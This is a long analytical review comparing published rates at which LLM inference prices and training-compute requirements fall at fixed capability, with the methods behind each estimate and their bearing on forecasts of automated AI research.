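# Falling inference costs and training compute efficiency: comparing the two rates and what they imply for automated AI research

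## The two rates and the apparent gap between them

A large language model is a program that generates text. Its developer uses a large amount of computing power once, to build it, and whoever operates it then uses a little more for each request. Researchers have tried to measure how fast the cost of each falls when the model's ability stays the same, and the two rates they found look very different.

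*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that the price of reaching a set score on a given test fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every 8.4 months, which is a little under a threefold reduction each year. Over two years, the median price trend would cut the price of using a given ability by a factor of 2,500, while the training trend would cut the compute needed to build it by a factor of about seven.

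### Training, inference and fixed capability

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, usually billions of them. During training, the developer's computers process a huge body of text and adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. In both stages the model handles text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers set prices per million tokens.

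The unit of computing is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Ho and colleagues use a standard approximation for training:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that apply a parameter to a token, and the other four compute how to adjust the parameter. Inference uses only the first two, so producing a token takes roughly 2N FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and running it takes about 20 billion FLOP per token.

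The number of parameters appears in both formulas, but the amount of data appears only in the one for training. A discovery that lets a smaller model reach the same score therefore saves compute in both training and use, while one that lets a model learn as much from less text saves compute only in training. This gives some reason to expect the compute needed to run a model to fall more slowly than the compute needed to train it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, cite the rule of thumb that parameters grow with the square root of training compute. If that relation held throughout, a 2.7-fold yearly fall in training compute would go with a fall of only about 1.6-fold in compute per token. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, instead expect training and running efficiency to improve at roughly similar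 rates. Either way, the yearly fall in compute per token would be far less than 50-fold.

The two rates are hard to compare partly because prices are measured in dollars and training compute is measured in operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's price table lists GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, at $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 in September 2022, with the same score of 43.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, on both dates. Cheaper chips, better software for running the model, or a lower profit margin could each produce such a cut, and the price alone is not enough to tell which. None of these would change the number of FLOP used to train GPT-3.

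Both measurements hold capability fixed. Researchers choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a score on it, then find the least money or compute needed to match that score at each date. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and correctly answered 33% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens. Prices fall more slowly within a market tier, where capability is not held fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is less than a twofold drop per year. These rates don't account for the improvement in each tier's models from year to year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available at each date through a benchmark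 rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew and reasoned at greater length before answering.

The difference between the two rates matters most to people who forecast what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. Runtime efficiency is how little inference compute a task takes at a given quality, and it determines how many copies of a model a fixed stock of chips can run. If the compute per task halves, the same chips can do the work of twice as many automated researchers. Training efficiency determines how good a model those chips can produce, though Eth and Davidson point out that a developer can instead use the gain to produce an equally good model at lower cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats runtime gains as growth in the number of automated researchers. In its model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove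 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. But three of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools to get this rate come from training, because the one inference estimate is based on few models and a short period. Using training estimates as a stopgap is reasonable only if the two rates are close.

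### Three ways of stating a rate

Some authors give a yearly factor, some a halving time and some a logarithm. The three carry the same information. If a cost falls by a factor F each year, then after t years it stands at F⁻ᵗ of its starting value. Setting that equal to one half and solving for t gives the halving time:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln F

The log rate is ln F, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. Economists usually call its units log points per year.

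If a price falls tenfold a year, its log rate is ln 10, or 2.30, and its halving time is 12 × ln 2 / 2.30 = 8.32 / 2.30, or 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson quote this figure from an informal analysis of the cost of running language models of equal performance since November 2021. A halving time of 8.4 months means 12 / 8.4 = 1.43 halvings a year, which is a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7, and a log rate of 0.99. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to 6.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year, so the estimate is rather uncertain and "threefold" is a convenient rounding.

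The choice of unit can mislead. Yearly factors of 9 and 900 differ by a factor of 100, but their log rates are 2.2 and 6.8, so the faster trend is about three times as fast. Percentages are more misleading, because a 30% yearly fall in cost is a factor of 1.43 (one divided by 0.7), while a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar is a factor of 1.30. Averages also depend on the unit. Eth and Davidson averaged halving times of about 8 months for training and about 4 months for running, and used 6 months for both, which is fourfold a year. Averaging the log rates would have given 5.3 months, or nearly fivefold a year.

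### What a price is made of

The comparison rests on an identity, true by definition, that breaks the cost of a task to the buyer into four parts:

cost per task = tokens per task × compute per token × hardware cost per unit of compute × (1 + markup over cost)

Tokens per task is how much text the model reads and writes to finish the task. Compute per token is the FLOP count from above. Hardware cost per unit of compute is what the operator pays for chips, power and buildings, divided by the number of operations it gets from them. The markup is what the provider charges above its cost, as a fraction of that cost. A provider that charges twice its cost has a markup of 1, so the last term is 2.

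Because the four terms multiply, their yearly factors multiply too, and the logarithms of those factors add. Suppose that in one year models come to use half as many tokens again per task, compute per token falls to a quarter, hardware cost falls by 30%, and competition pushes providers from charging 2 times their cost to charging 1.6 times. (These numbers are invented.)

| Term | Yearly factor of decline | Log rate |
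|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 0.67 (a rise) | −0.41 |
| Compute per token | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| Hardware cost per unit of compute | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| 1 + markup | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Cost per task | 4.76 | 1.56 |

The buyer's price falls almost fivefold, while runtime efficiency, which covers only the first two rows, improves by a factor of 2.7. In this made-up year, that improvement almost exactly matches the training estimate, and the whole apparent gap comes from hardware and markup.

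The first row is easy to overlook because most published prices are per token. Epoch AI checked whether token counts distorted its trends and found the largest discrepancy at the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, on GPQA Diamond. The price per token fell 400-fold a year, but the cost of running the whole test fell 200-fold, so the number of tokens used must have roughly doubled each year. This difference is small in log terms, taking 0.69 off a rate of 5.99.

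Shrinking markups can lower prices only so far. A provider that charges three times its cost can cut its price threefold by giving up its profit, but cutting further without lowering its costs would mean selling at a loss. Falling margins can therefore make prices fall faster for a year or two, but they cannot sustain that pace.

Chips that serve a language model spend part of their time waiting, and software that keeps them busier lowers the cost of each useful operation without changing the chips or the model. An analyst who removes only the trend in chip prices from the fall in inference costs therefore counts this saving as a software gain. That is the right way to count it when estimating how many copies of a model a fixed stock of chips can run.

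### The gap in a common unit

The table below puts the published rates side by side. The training row counts operations and all the others count dollars.

| What falls | Source | Yearly factor | Halving time (months) | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token at a fixed score, slowest trend | Epoch AI | 9 | 3.8 | 2.20 |
| The same, median trend | Epoch AI | 50 | 2.1 | 3.91 |
| The same, fastest trend | Epoch AI | 900 | 1.2 | 6.80 |
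| Price of a whole benchmark at a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 | 5.2 to 3.6 | 1.61 to 2.30 |
| The same, adjusted for hardware and competition | Gundlach and colleagues | about 3 | 7.6 | 1.10 |
| Price per token in the economy tier, capability not fixed | Du | 1.9 | 13.2 | 0.63 |
| Training compute at fixed performance | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | 8.4 | 0.99 |

In log terms, Epoch AI's median price trend is about four times as fast as the training trend, and even its slowest is more than twice as fast. Gundlach and colleagues start with a much slower price trend, and their adjusted rate is within about a tenth of the training rate. That agreement is suggestive, but both numbers have wide error bars and it could easily be a coincidence.

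The two rates also measure slightly different things, even after the conversion from dollars to operations. Ho and colleagues count only improvements in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out later improvements, such as those from fine-tuning a model on selected examples or prompting it to reason step by step. A price series includes those gains because it counts any model that reaches the score, regardless of method. This difference would make the price trend faster than the training trend even if hardware costs and markups had stayed constant.

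The studies also measure capability differently. Ho and colleagues hold fixed how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection, whereas the price studies mostly hold fixed a score on exam-style questions. A developer can raise an exam score by training on similar questions, which makes a cheap model look more capable than it is.

The two rates come from periods that hardly overlap. The training data run from 2012 to 2023, while Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* dates the price declines to between April 2023 and March 2025. Progress in training efficiency may have sped up or slowed down since 2023, which an average over the earlier eleven years would not show. There may also be no single training rate to compare with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the measured gains are far smaller for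 small training runs than for large ones.

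## Measuring how fast the price of a fixed capability falls

The yearly rate of decline is estimated by fitting an exponential curve to the lowest price at which a model could reach a chosen benchmark score at each date. The estimate depends on the benchmark, the score, the models included and the fitting method. These choices explain much of the spread in published rates, which range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

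### Following the cheapest model that passes

Epoch AI applied this procedure to six benchmarks in its 2025 price study. It used the scores of models that had set a record on each benchmark as targets. For each target score, it kept only the models that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the remaining prices, and the slope of that line is the log rate. It discarded any trend with fewer than four data points.

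Six models remain when the target is GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond:

| Release | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Between the first and last rows, the price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. The fitted line falls faster, at 40-fold a year, because it also uses the rows in between, and nearly all of the drop had happened by May 2024. Refitting the line without Phi 4, one of the six models, nearly doubles the rate to about 75-fold a year.

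Estimates from short series are even more fragile. The fastest trend in the data, about 900-fold a year, is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. It rests on four models released within seven months of each other, during which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. The 900-fold figure extrapolates that pace to a full year. The slowest trend, about ninefold a year, is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test, and it covers 18 months.

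Providers charge separately for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output), so each price in these series is a weighted average of the two. Epoch AI gave the input price three times the weight of the output price. It used the developer's own price where there was one, and otherwise the median price among the companies that served the model.

Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, had already used a simpler version of the method for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The price of scoring 42% on MMLU fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021, when only GPT-3 could reach that score, to $0.06 three years later, which is 1,000-fold, or tenfold a year. The price of scoring 83% had fallen about 62-fold since March 2023, or around 12-fold a year. Epoch AI's prices for matching GPT-3 on MMLU fall about 12-fold a year, close to Appenzeller's tenfold.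 Every MMLU trend in Epoch AI's data is slower than the median of all its trends, 50-fold a year, which comes mostly from harder benchmarks and more recent targets.

### Regressing the cost of a run on score and date

Following the cheapest model uses only the few models that set a new low price at one target. Gundlach and colleagues instead pooled models with many different scores and let a regression adjust for the differences:

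ln(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date + error

The cost of a run is the number of tokens a model used on the whole benchmark multiplied by the price per token. With dates measured in years, β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score, so cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, so cost falls about 5.3-fold each year.

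The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near the top, where each further point is harder to gain. Going from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to the logit, while going from 90% to 99%, less than a quarter as many percentage points, adds 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues chose the logit because earlier research had found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. The logit turns that curve into a roughly straight line against log cost, which a linear regression can fit.

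The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and come from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks model prices and scores. The token counts come from Epoch AI's benchmark runs. Each price change counts as a new data point, so GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, has only 21 points from 19 models. The third benchmark, AIME, consists of competition mathematics problems.

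The main estimates use only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Data points | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 | 1.6 |

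The headline range of five- to tenfold comes from rounding the rates in the first column. The software interval extends below 1, so those data are compatible with no fall.

Restricting the sample to the frontier raises the estimated rate of price decline on all three benchmarks. This filter tends to steepen the trend because it removes late models that were expensive for their score, while early models have few predecessors that could rule them out. It still suits a buyer who always chooses the cheapest adequate model. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to developers who were aiming for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed. They also left out cases where a model's price rose, which usually happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. Including price cuts but not increases may steepen the trend a little further.

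A pooled regression also assumes that cost falls at the same rate at every score, but the rates differ widely. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA Diamond into score bands, they found that cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. They got no good fit for scores between 40% and 60%. The pooled figure of 5.3 is therefore an average of very different trends.

When the points are scattered, the estimated rate also depends on which variable is regressed on the other. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, the cost of matching a given accuracy halved about every two months between 2023 and 2025. An ordinary regression of log cost on date gives a halving time of 2.37 months, or a yearly fall of about 33-fold, while regressing date on log cost gives 1.67 months, or about 146-fold.

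### Other ways of holding quality fixed

A cheap model that is often wrong may cost more per correct answer than an expensive one that is usually right. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs 4 cents on average. This calculation assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer and try again after a wrong one. If the buyer cannot check answers cheaply, the true cost is higher.

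For each problem they took the lowest such cost among the available models, with a human expert's fee as one of the options. Between May 2024 and February 2025 the cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months. Gundlach and colleagues restate the results as yearly falls of 24.5-fold on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. The expert's fee probably explains part of this difference. A problem that no model can solve costs the expert's fee, so the average falls mainly as models solve more problems. An average AIME problem cost $14.01 with only GPT-4o and an expert to choose from, and $2.03 with o3-mini, a later reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). Most of the $2.03 was probably still experts' fees.

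The price of a fixed score is harder to define for reasoning models, because the same model scores higher when its user pays for it to reason longer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines "expenditure at fixed score" as the least money a given model needs to reach the target score. This amount is finite only if the model can reach the target at all. A benchmark run at one reasoning setting shows one point on the curve of score against spending, and the model might have reached the same target for less money at a lower setting.

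Economists who build price indices usually want an average for the whole market, which the cheapest model does not give them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 listed prices with a single capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu's main index comes from a regression of this form:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a given capability changes over time, which economists call a hedonic index. The alternative is to track the listed price of each model from month to month. The two measures differ widely here because developers rarely change the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of existing models fell 7% a year (0.07 in logs), while the hedonic index fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year (0.51 in logs,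 with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89). Other treatments of the error in the capability scale, and a narrower set of benchmarks, give central estimates between 1.4-fold and 2.4-fold a year.

Zhu's data do not establish a fall in the price per completed task, but this evidence is weak because it applies token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to every earlier month. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a much faster fall, 13-fold year over year. This matches an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who, by Zhu's account, tracked the cheapest way of completing tasks across models, reasoning settings and token budgets since 2023. Zhu's task series covers only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier and, as Zhu acknowledges, cannot test their result.

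| Study | What stays fixed | Price of | Period | Yearly factor of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | MMLU score | a token | 2021 to 2024 | 10 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | score on one of six benchmarks | a token | mostly 2023 to early 2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Erol and colleagues | a correct answer | an answer | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2 and 24.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | score on one of three benchmarks | a benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
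| Zhu | place on a capability scale | a token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | a completed task | a task | since 2023 | 13 |
| Du | price tier only | a token | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

### Why the rates disagree

Much of the spread comes from how recently a model first reached the target score. When a capability is new, only one large, expensive model has it. Within a year or so, several developers have smaller models that match it, and the price drops steeply. After that, there is less room for the price to fall. In the GPT-4 series above, the price fell from $6.00 to $0.13 in under three months of 2024, then by one cent over the next seven months. Each of Epoch AI's trends starts with the launch of a record-setting model, so each includes the steep early drop.

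Zhu's series starts in January 2025 for models at every capability level, including levels that were already cheap by then. As a check, Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability level, a method close to Epoch AI's. Above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.7-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found in their lowest band. Above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3-fold a year, but that figure is very uncertain because only seven models exceeded that level at the start.

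The period studied also affects the rate, but the studies disagree about how. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their rate is lower than Epoch AI's partly because they left out the technology's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. But when Epoch AI dropped its own data from before January 2024, its median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold, and the rate rose even for scores that models had reached before 2024. Both observations would make sense if prices fell exceptionally fast in 2024 and more slowly afterwards. Du has some evidence for this. An index of the quality that a dollar buys rose 4.1-fold between the first and last quarters of 2024 but less than 4% over the next year, though the quality scores behind it are a rough composite. Zhu's price index fell during 2025, with half of its total movement coming in two months when cheap new models entered, and did not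 fall between January and July 2026. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure from September 2026 covers the whole period since 2023, so it does not settle whether the decline has slowed recently.

A market average also moves differently from the lowest price for a fixed capability. A hedonic index values an improvement at the price premium it carries at the time, and that premium is small. In Zhu's main estimate, one standard deviation of capability adds only about 75% to a model's price. A buyer who needs a fixed ability and always switches to the cheapest model that has it saves far more than that. The result also depends on how the index weights models. For 56 models with recorded usage in 2025, Zhu's index fell about sevenfold a year with equal weights and about 21-fold when weighted by usage. The intervals are wide, but weighting all listings equally may understate what buyers actually save.

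Du's rates are the slowest in the table because of how Du sorts models. The tiers are based on price, so a model that becomes much cheaper moves to a lower tier, and the higher tier's trend doesn't include the drop. The sorting is also inconsistent, since GPT-4 at $30 appears in the mid-range series but meets the definition of a flagship. For flagship models, the exponential curve explains only 3% of the variation in log price.

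The choice between token prices and run costs probably matters less for the years before reasoning models became common than for 2025 onwards. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models from its study, and the largest discrepancy it found, a factor of two in the yearly rate, is too small to reduce a median of 50 to 5 or 10.

### How a price trend can mislead

In a price series, a small model tuned to exam-style questions counts as a cheap substitute for larger, more useful models. Developers may also accidentally train on the benchmark's own questions. Epoch AI notes that the use of benchmark knowledge in training seems to have become more common since 2024, when its price trends speed up. Many of these trends also share models. Phi 4 is the last and cheapest point in nine of the 21, so if its scores overstate its ability, all nine rates would be wrong, some too high and others too low. At the level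 of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, Phi 4 cut the lowest price from $2.19 to $0.12, which steepens the trend. In the GPT-4 series above, it lowered the price by only one cent after seven months, which flattens the trend.

Epoch AI's set also includes Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and there is no fixed list of questions to memorise. Phi 4 is not among the cheapest models there, yet prices in the four Arena trends still fall by about 10- to 240-fold a year. Memorised exam questions cannot explain those falls, though the Arena is an imperfect check because developers can tune a model to please voters.

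Zhu's audit suggests that the effect of contamination can still be large. Zhu used ten benchmarks to put old and new models on one scale, and could test nine of them for signs of contamination. On six, scores drifted with the models' release year in a way consistent with contamination. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models but shrank the measured capability gaps between them, and in one version of the index the yearly fall in price dropped from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold. A price index depends on the size of those gaps as well as the ranking, so a stable ranking is not much reassurance. The drift does not prove contamination, since newer models may have genuinely improved more on some tests than on others.

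Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the earlier price study less than ideal evidence because it leaves out reasoning models and tasks where longer output helps, and because it is probably unusually vulnerable to models tuned to the benchmarks.

Prices can be unrepresentative. Some providers offer a model free as a promotion, and Gundlach and colleagues removed those entries. A price below cost is harder to spot, and a method that always selects the cheapest offer is especially likely to select it. A constant subsidy would leave the measured rate of decline unchanged, but one that begins or grows during the period would look like technical progress. Zhu uses public list prices, which leave out bulk discounts. If those discounts grew over the period, buyers' actual prices fell faster than the index. Price can also follow cost loosely. In Du's example from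 early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its reasoning model R1, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Separating such margins from technical progress requires further evidence, which the section on hardware and profit margins discusses.

### Token use at a fixed score

The number of tokens needed to reach a fixed score can fall as well as rise. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, reached the same score in December 2025 with about 5 million.

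Token use fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months, but the cost of the run fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. At annual rates, tokens per task fell about 25-fold while the price per token rose almost fivefold, so the cost per task fell about fivefold. Anyone who tracked only the price per token would have concluded that the capability was becoming more expensive.

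This is one pair of models on one benchmark, which is too little to infer a general rate of token savings. It does fit a wider change in how developers train reasoning models. The first ones often wrote very long working, and later ones can reach the same answers with less. Epoch AI gives the example of Anthropic, which substantially shortened its models' reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. These savings presumably run out as the working approaches the shortest length that still gives a right answer.

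### The rising cost of the best models

The cost of using the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, even as the price of reaching a fixed score fell. By their arithmetic, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement in score takes a hundred times as much of it, the cost of the best result rises tenfold. The range is rough because only seven of the models they studied set a record on GPQA Diamond, and only five did on each of the other two benchmarks. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

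Some of the apparent progress in capability comes from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose over time, first ignoring cost and then holding it fixed. Among frontier models on GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed reduced the yearly gain in the logit of the score from 1.30 to 0.68. Starting from a score of 50%, a year of progress would lead to 79% at the first rate and 66% at the second. The reduction was much smaller on AIME (from 2.6 to 2.2) and SWE-bench Verified (from 1.1 to 0.89).

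The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this rising cost could undercut forecasts of what AI agents will do. He focuses on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has grown exponentially, but so have the models. Over seven years, their parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that would multiply the compute for a task by 400 million before any savings. Ord accepts that researchers have found massive efficiencies, but he still thinks it plausible that the cost of the performance METR measures has grown exponentially. If task length and cost both tripled every year, the cost per hour of human work replaced would stay the same.

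He also expects the burden to last because of how reinforcement learning works. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. According to Epoch AI's summary of his argument, it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over many users, but longer outputs add to the cost every time someone uses the model. He also reads OpenAI's charts for o1 as showing that extra training is a poor substitute for longer outputs. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the AIME score from around 20% to around 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times as much training.

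Epoch AI disputes both parts. The charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and a better training algorithm can make the slope much steeper. More importantly for prices, a high cost at launch need not stay high. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI also concedes that the decline may slow, since a model may need some minimum size for general work as an agent. Small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so benchmarks may overstate the fall in cost.

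Much of this disagreement is about which buyer matters. Epoch AI has reasonably strong evidence that prices fall for a buyer who needs a fixed capability and can wait. Ord is concerned with buyers who always want the best model. They pay the launch price every time, so falling prices for last year's capabilities do not help them much. The rising cost of record-setting runs gives his concern some support.

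The dollar cost of a benchmark run does not show whether the best models are becoming too expensive to use, however, because those models also do longer and more valuable tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of AI work with the cost of paying people to do the same tasks. It found no upward trend in that ratio at the task lengths that successive models could just manage, and progress was about as fast when it capped spending at a fixed fraction of the human cost. This is the most direct evidence against Ord's worry, but Redwood Research acknowledges a weakness in it. Models complete few of the longest tasks, and the ones they do complete are probably the cheap ones. Redwood Research replies that only successes lengthen the time horizon, so only their cost matters for the trend. That is a fair defence of the trend, but a company that also has to pay for failed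 attempts would face a higher bill.

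## Measuring how fast training compute needs fall

Providers publish their prices for running models, but developers often keep their training compute secret. Estimates of how fast training compute needs fall therefore rely on outsiders' guesses about compute, and on stronger statistical assumptions than estimates of price trends do. The usual reference point is Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. It is best read as a historical baseline, because its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. Later estimates range from about twofold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different kinds of progress.

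### A scaling law that shifts over time

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trained on. Ho and colleagues began with a widely used one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

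Ho and colleagues then assumed that each parameter and each token becomes worth more every year, at constant rates g_N and g_D. A model trained t years after some reference date behaves like an older model with more parameters and more data:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Putting these "effective" quantities in place of N and D makes the scaling law depend on the date. Fitting it to models of many sizes and dates gives estimates of the two rates. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the rates add:

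halving time in years = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

A halving time of 8.4 months means the two rates sum to about 0.99 per year. If they were equal, a developer could reach the same loss a year later with about 39% fewer parameters and 39% fewer tokens, and so with 37% of the compute.

The split between parameter savings and data savings matters here because only a saving in parameters makes a model cheaper to run. Ho and colleagues compared 12 pairs of older and newer models and divided each improvement among four causes: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. In every pair, better use of data contributed about seven or eight times as much as better use of parameters. This is some evidence that compute per token falls more slowly than training compute, but it is weak because a developer who gets more out of each token can choose a smaller model and train it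 for longer.

The dataset has 231 usable models, with results from about 200 papers and from the researchers' own tests of 25 models. To choose among about 90 versions of the formula, the researchers repeatedly left out one model, refitted the formula and checked how well it predicted the missing result. The preferred version explains about 91% of the variation in those results. The ten best versions together give a similar median halving time, 7.8 months, but a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. This interval means that compute needs fall by a factor of between 1.6 and 256 per year.

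The interval is this wide partly because developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. A researcher who worked on the baseline concedes in Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower.

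Small differences in the rate also compound into very different totals. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but a halving time of exactly 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period. The dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving, and Ho and colleagues warn against concluding that modern methods would let a tiny model match a very large one.

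### Estimates from newer models

Two studies from late 2025 replaced text prediction with broader measures of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers then found the capabilities and difficulties that best fit 1,324 published scores. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

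They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute improves capability, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. The three families that met this condition were all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's rise through compute alone would take e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, times as much compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls about sixfold a year.

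Because the calculation divides by k, a small error in k changes the result a lot. Using only Llama 2 gives a fourfold yearly fall (95% interval 1 to 10), while using only Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall (7 to 50). Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their estimate is higher than the 2024 baseline, but its range, from no progress to 50-fold, is too wide to be much evidence against that baseline.

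Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. They calculated the rate of efficiency progress as what remains after removing the growth in compute:

log rate of efficiency = (log rate of time horizon / γ) − log rate of training compute

The constant γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. The paper's estimate of γ is about 0.454. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a log rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, the rate at which training compute would have to grow to produce that trend without better methods. If training compute actually grows about fourfold a year, that accounts for 1.39 and leaves 1.23 for better methods. The paper's own calculation from the METR data gives 1.265, which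 means compute needs fall about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9- to 37-fold.

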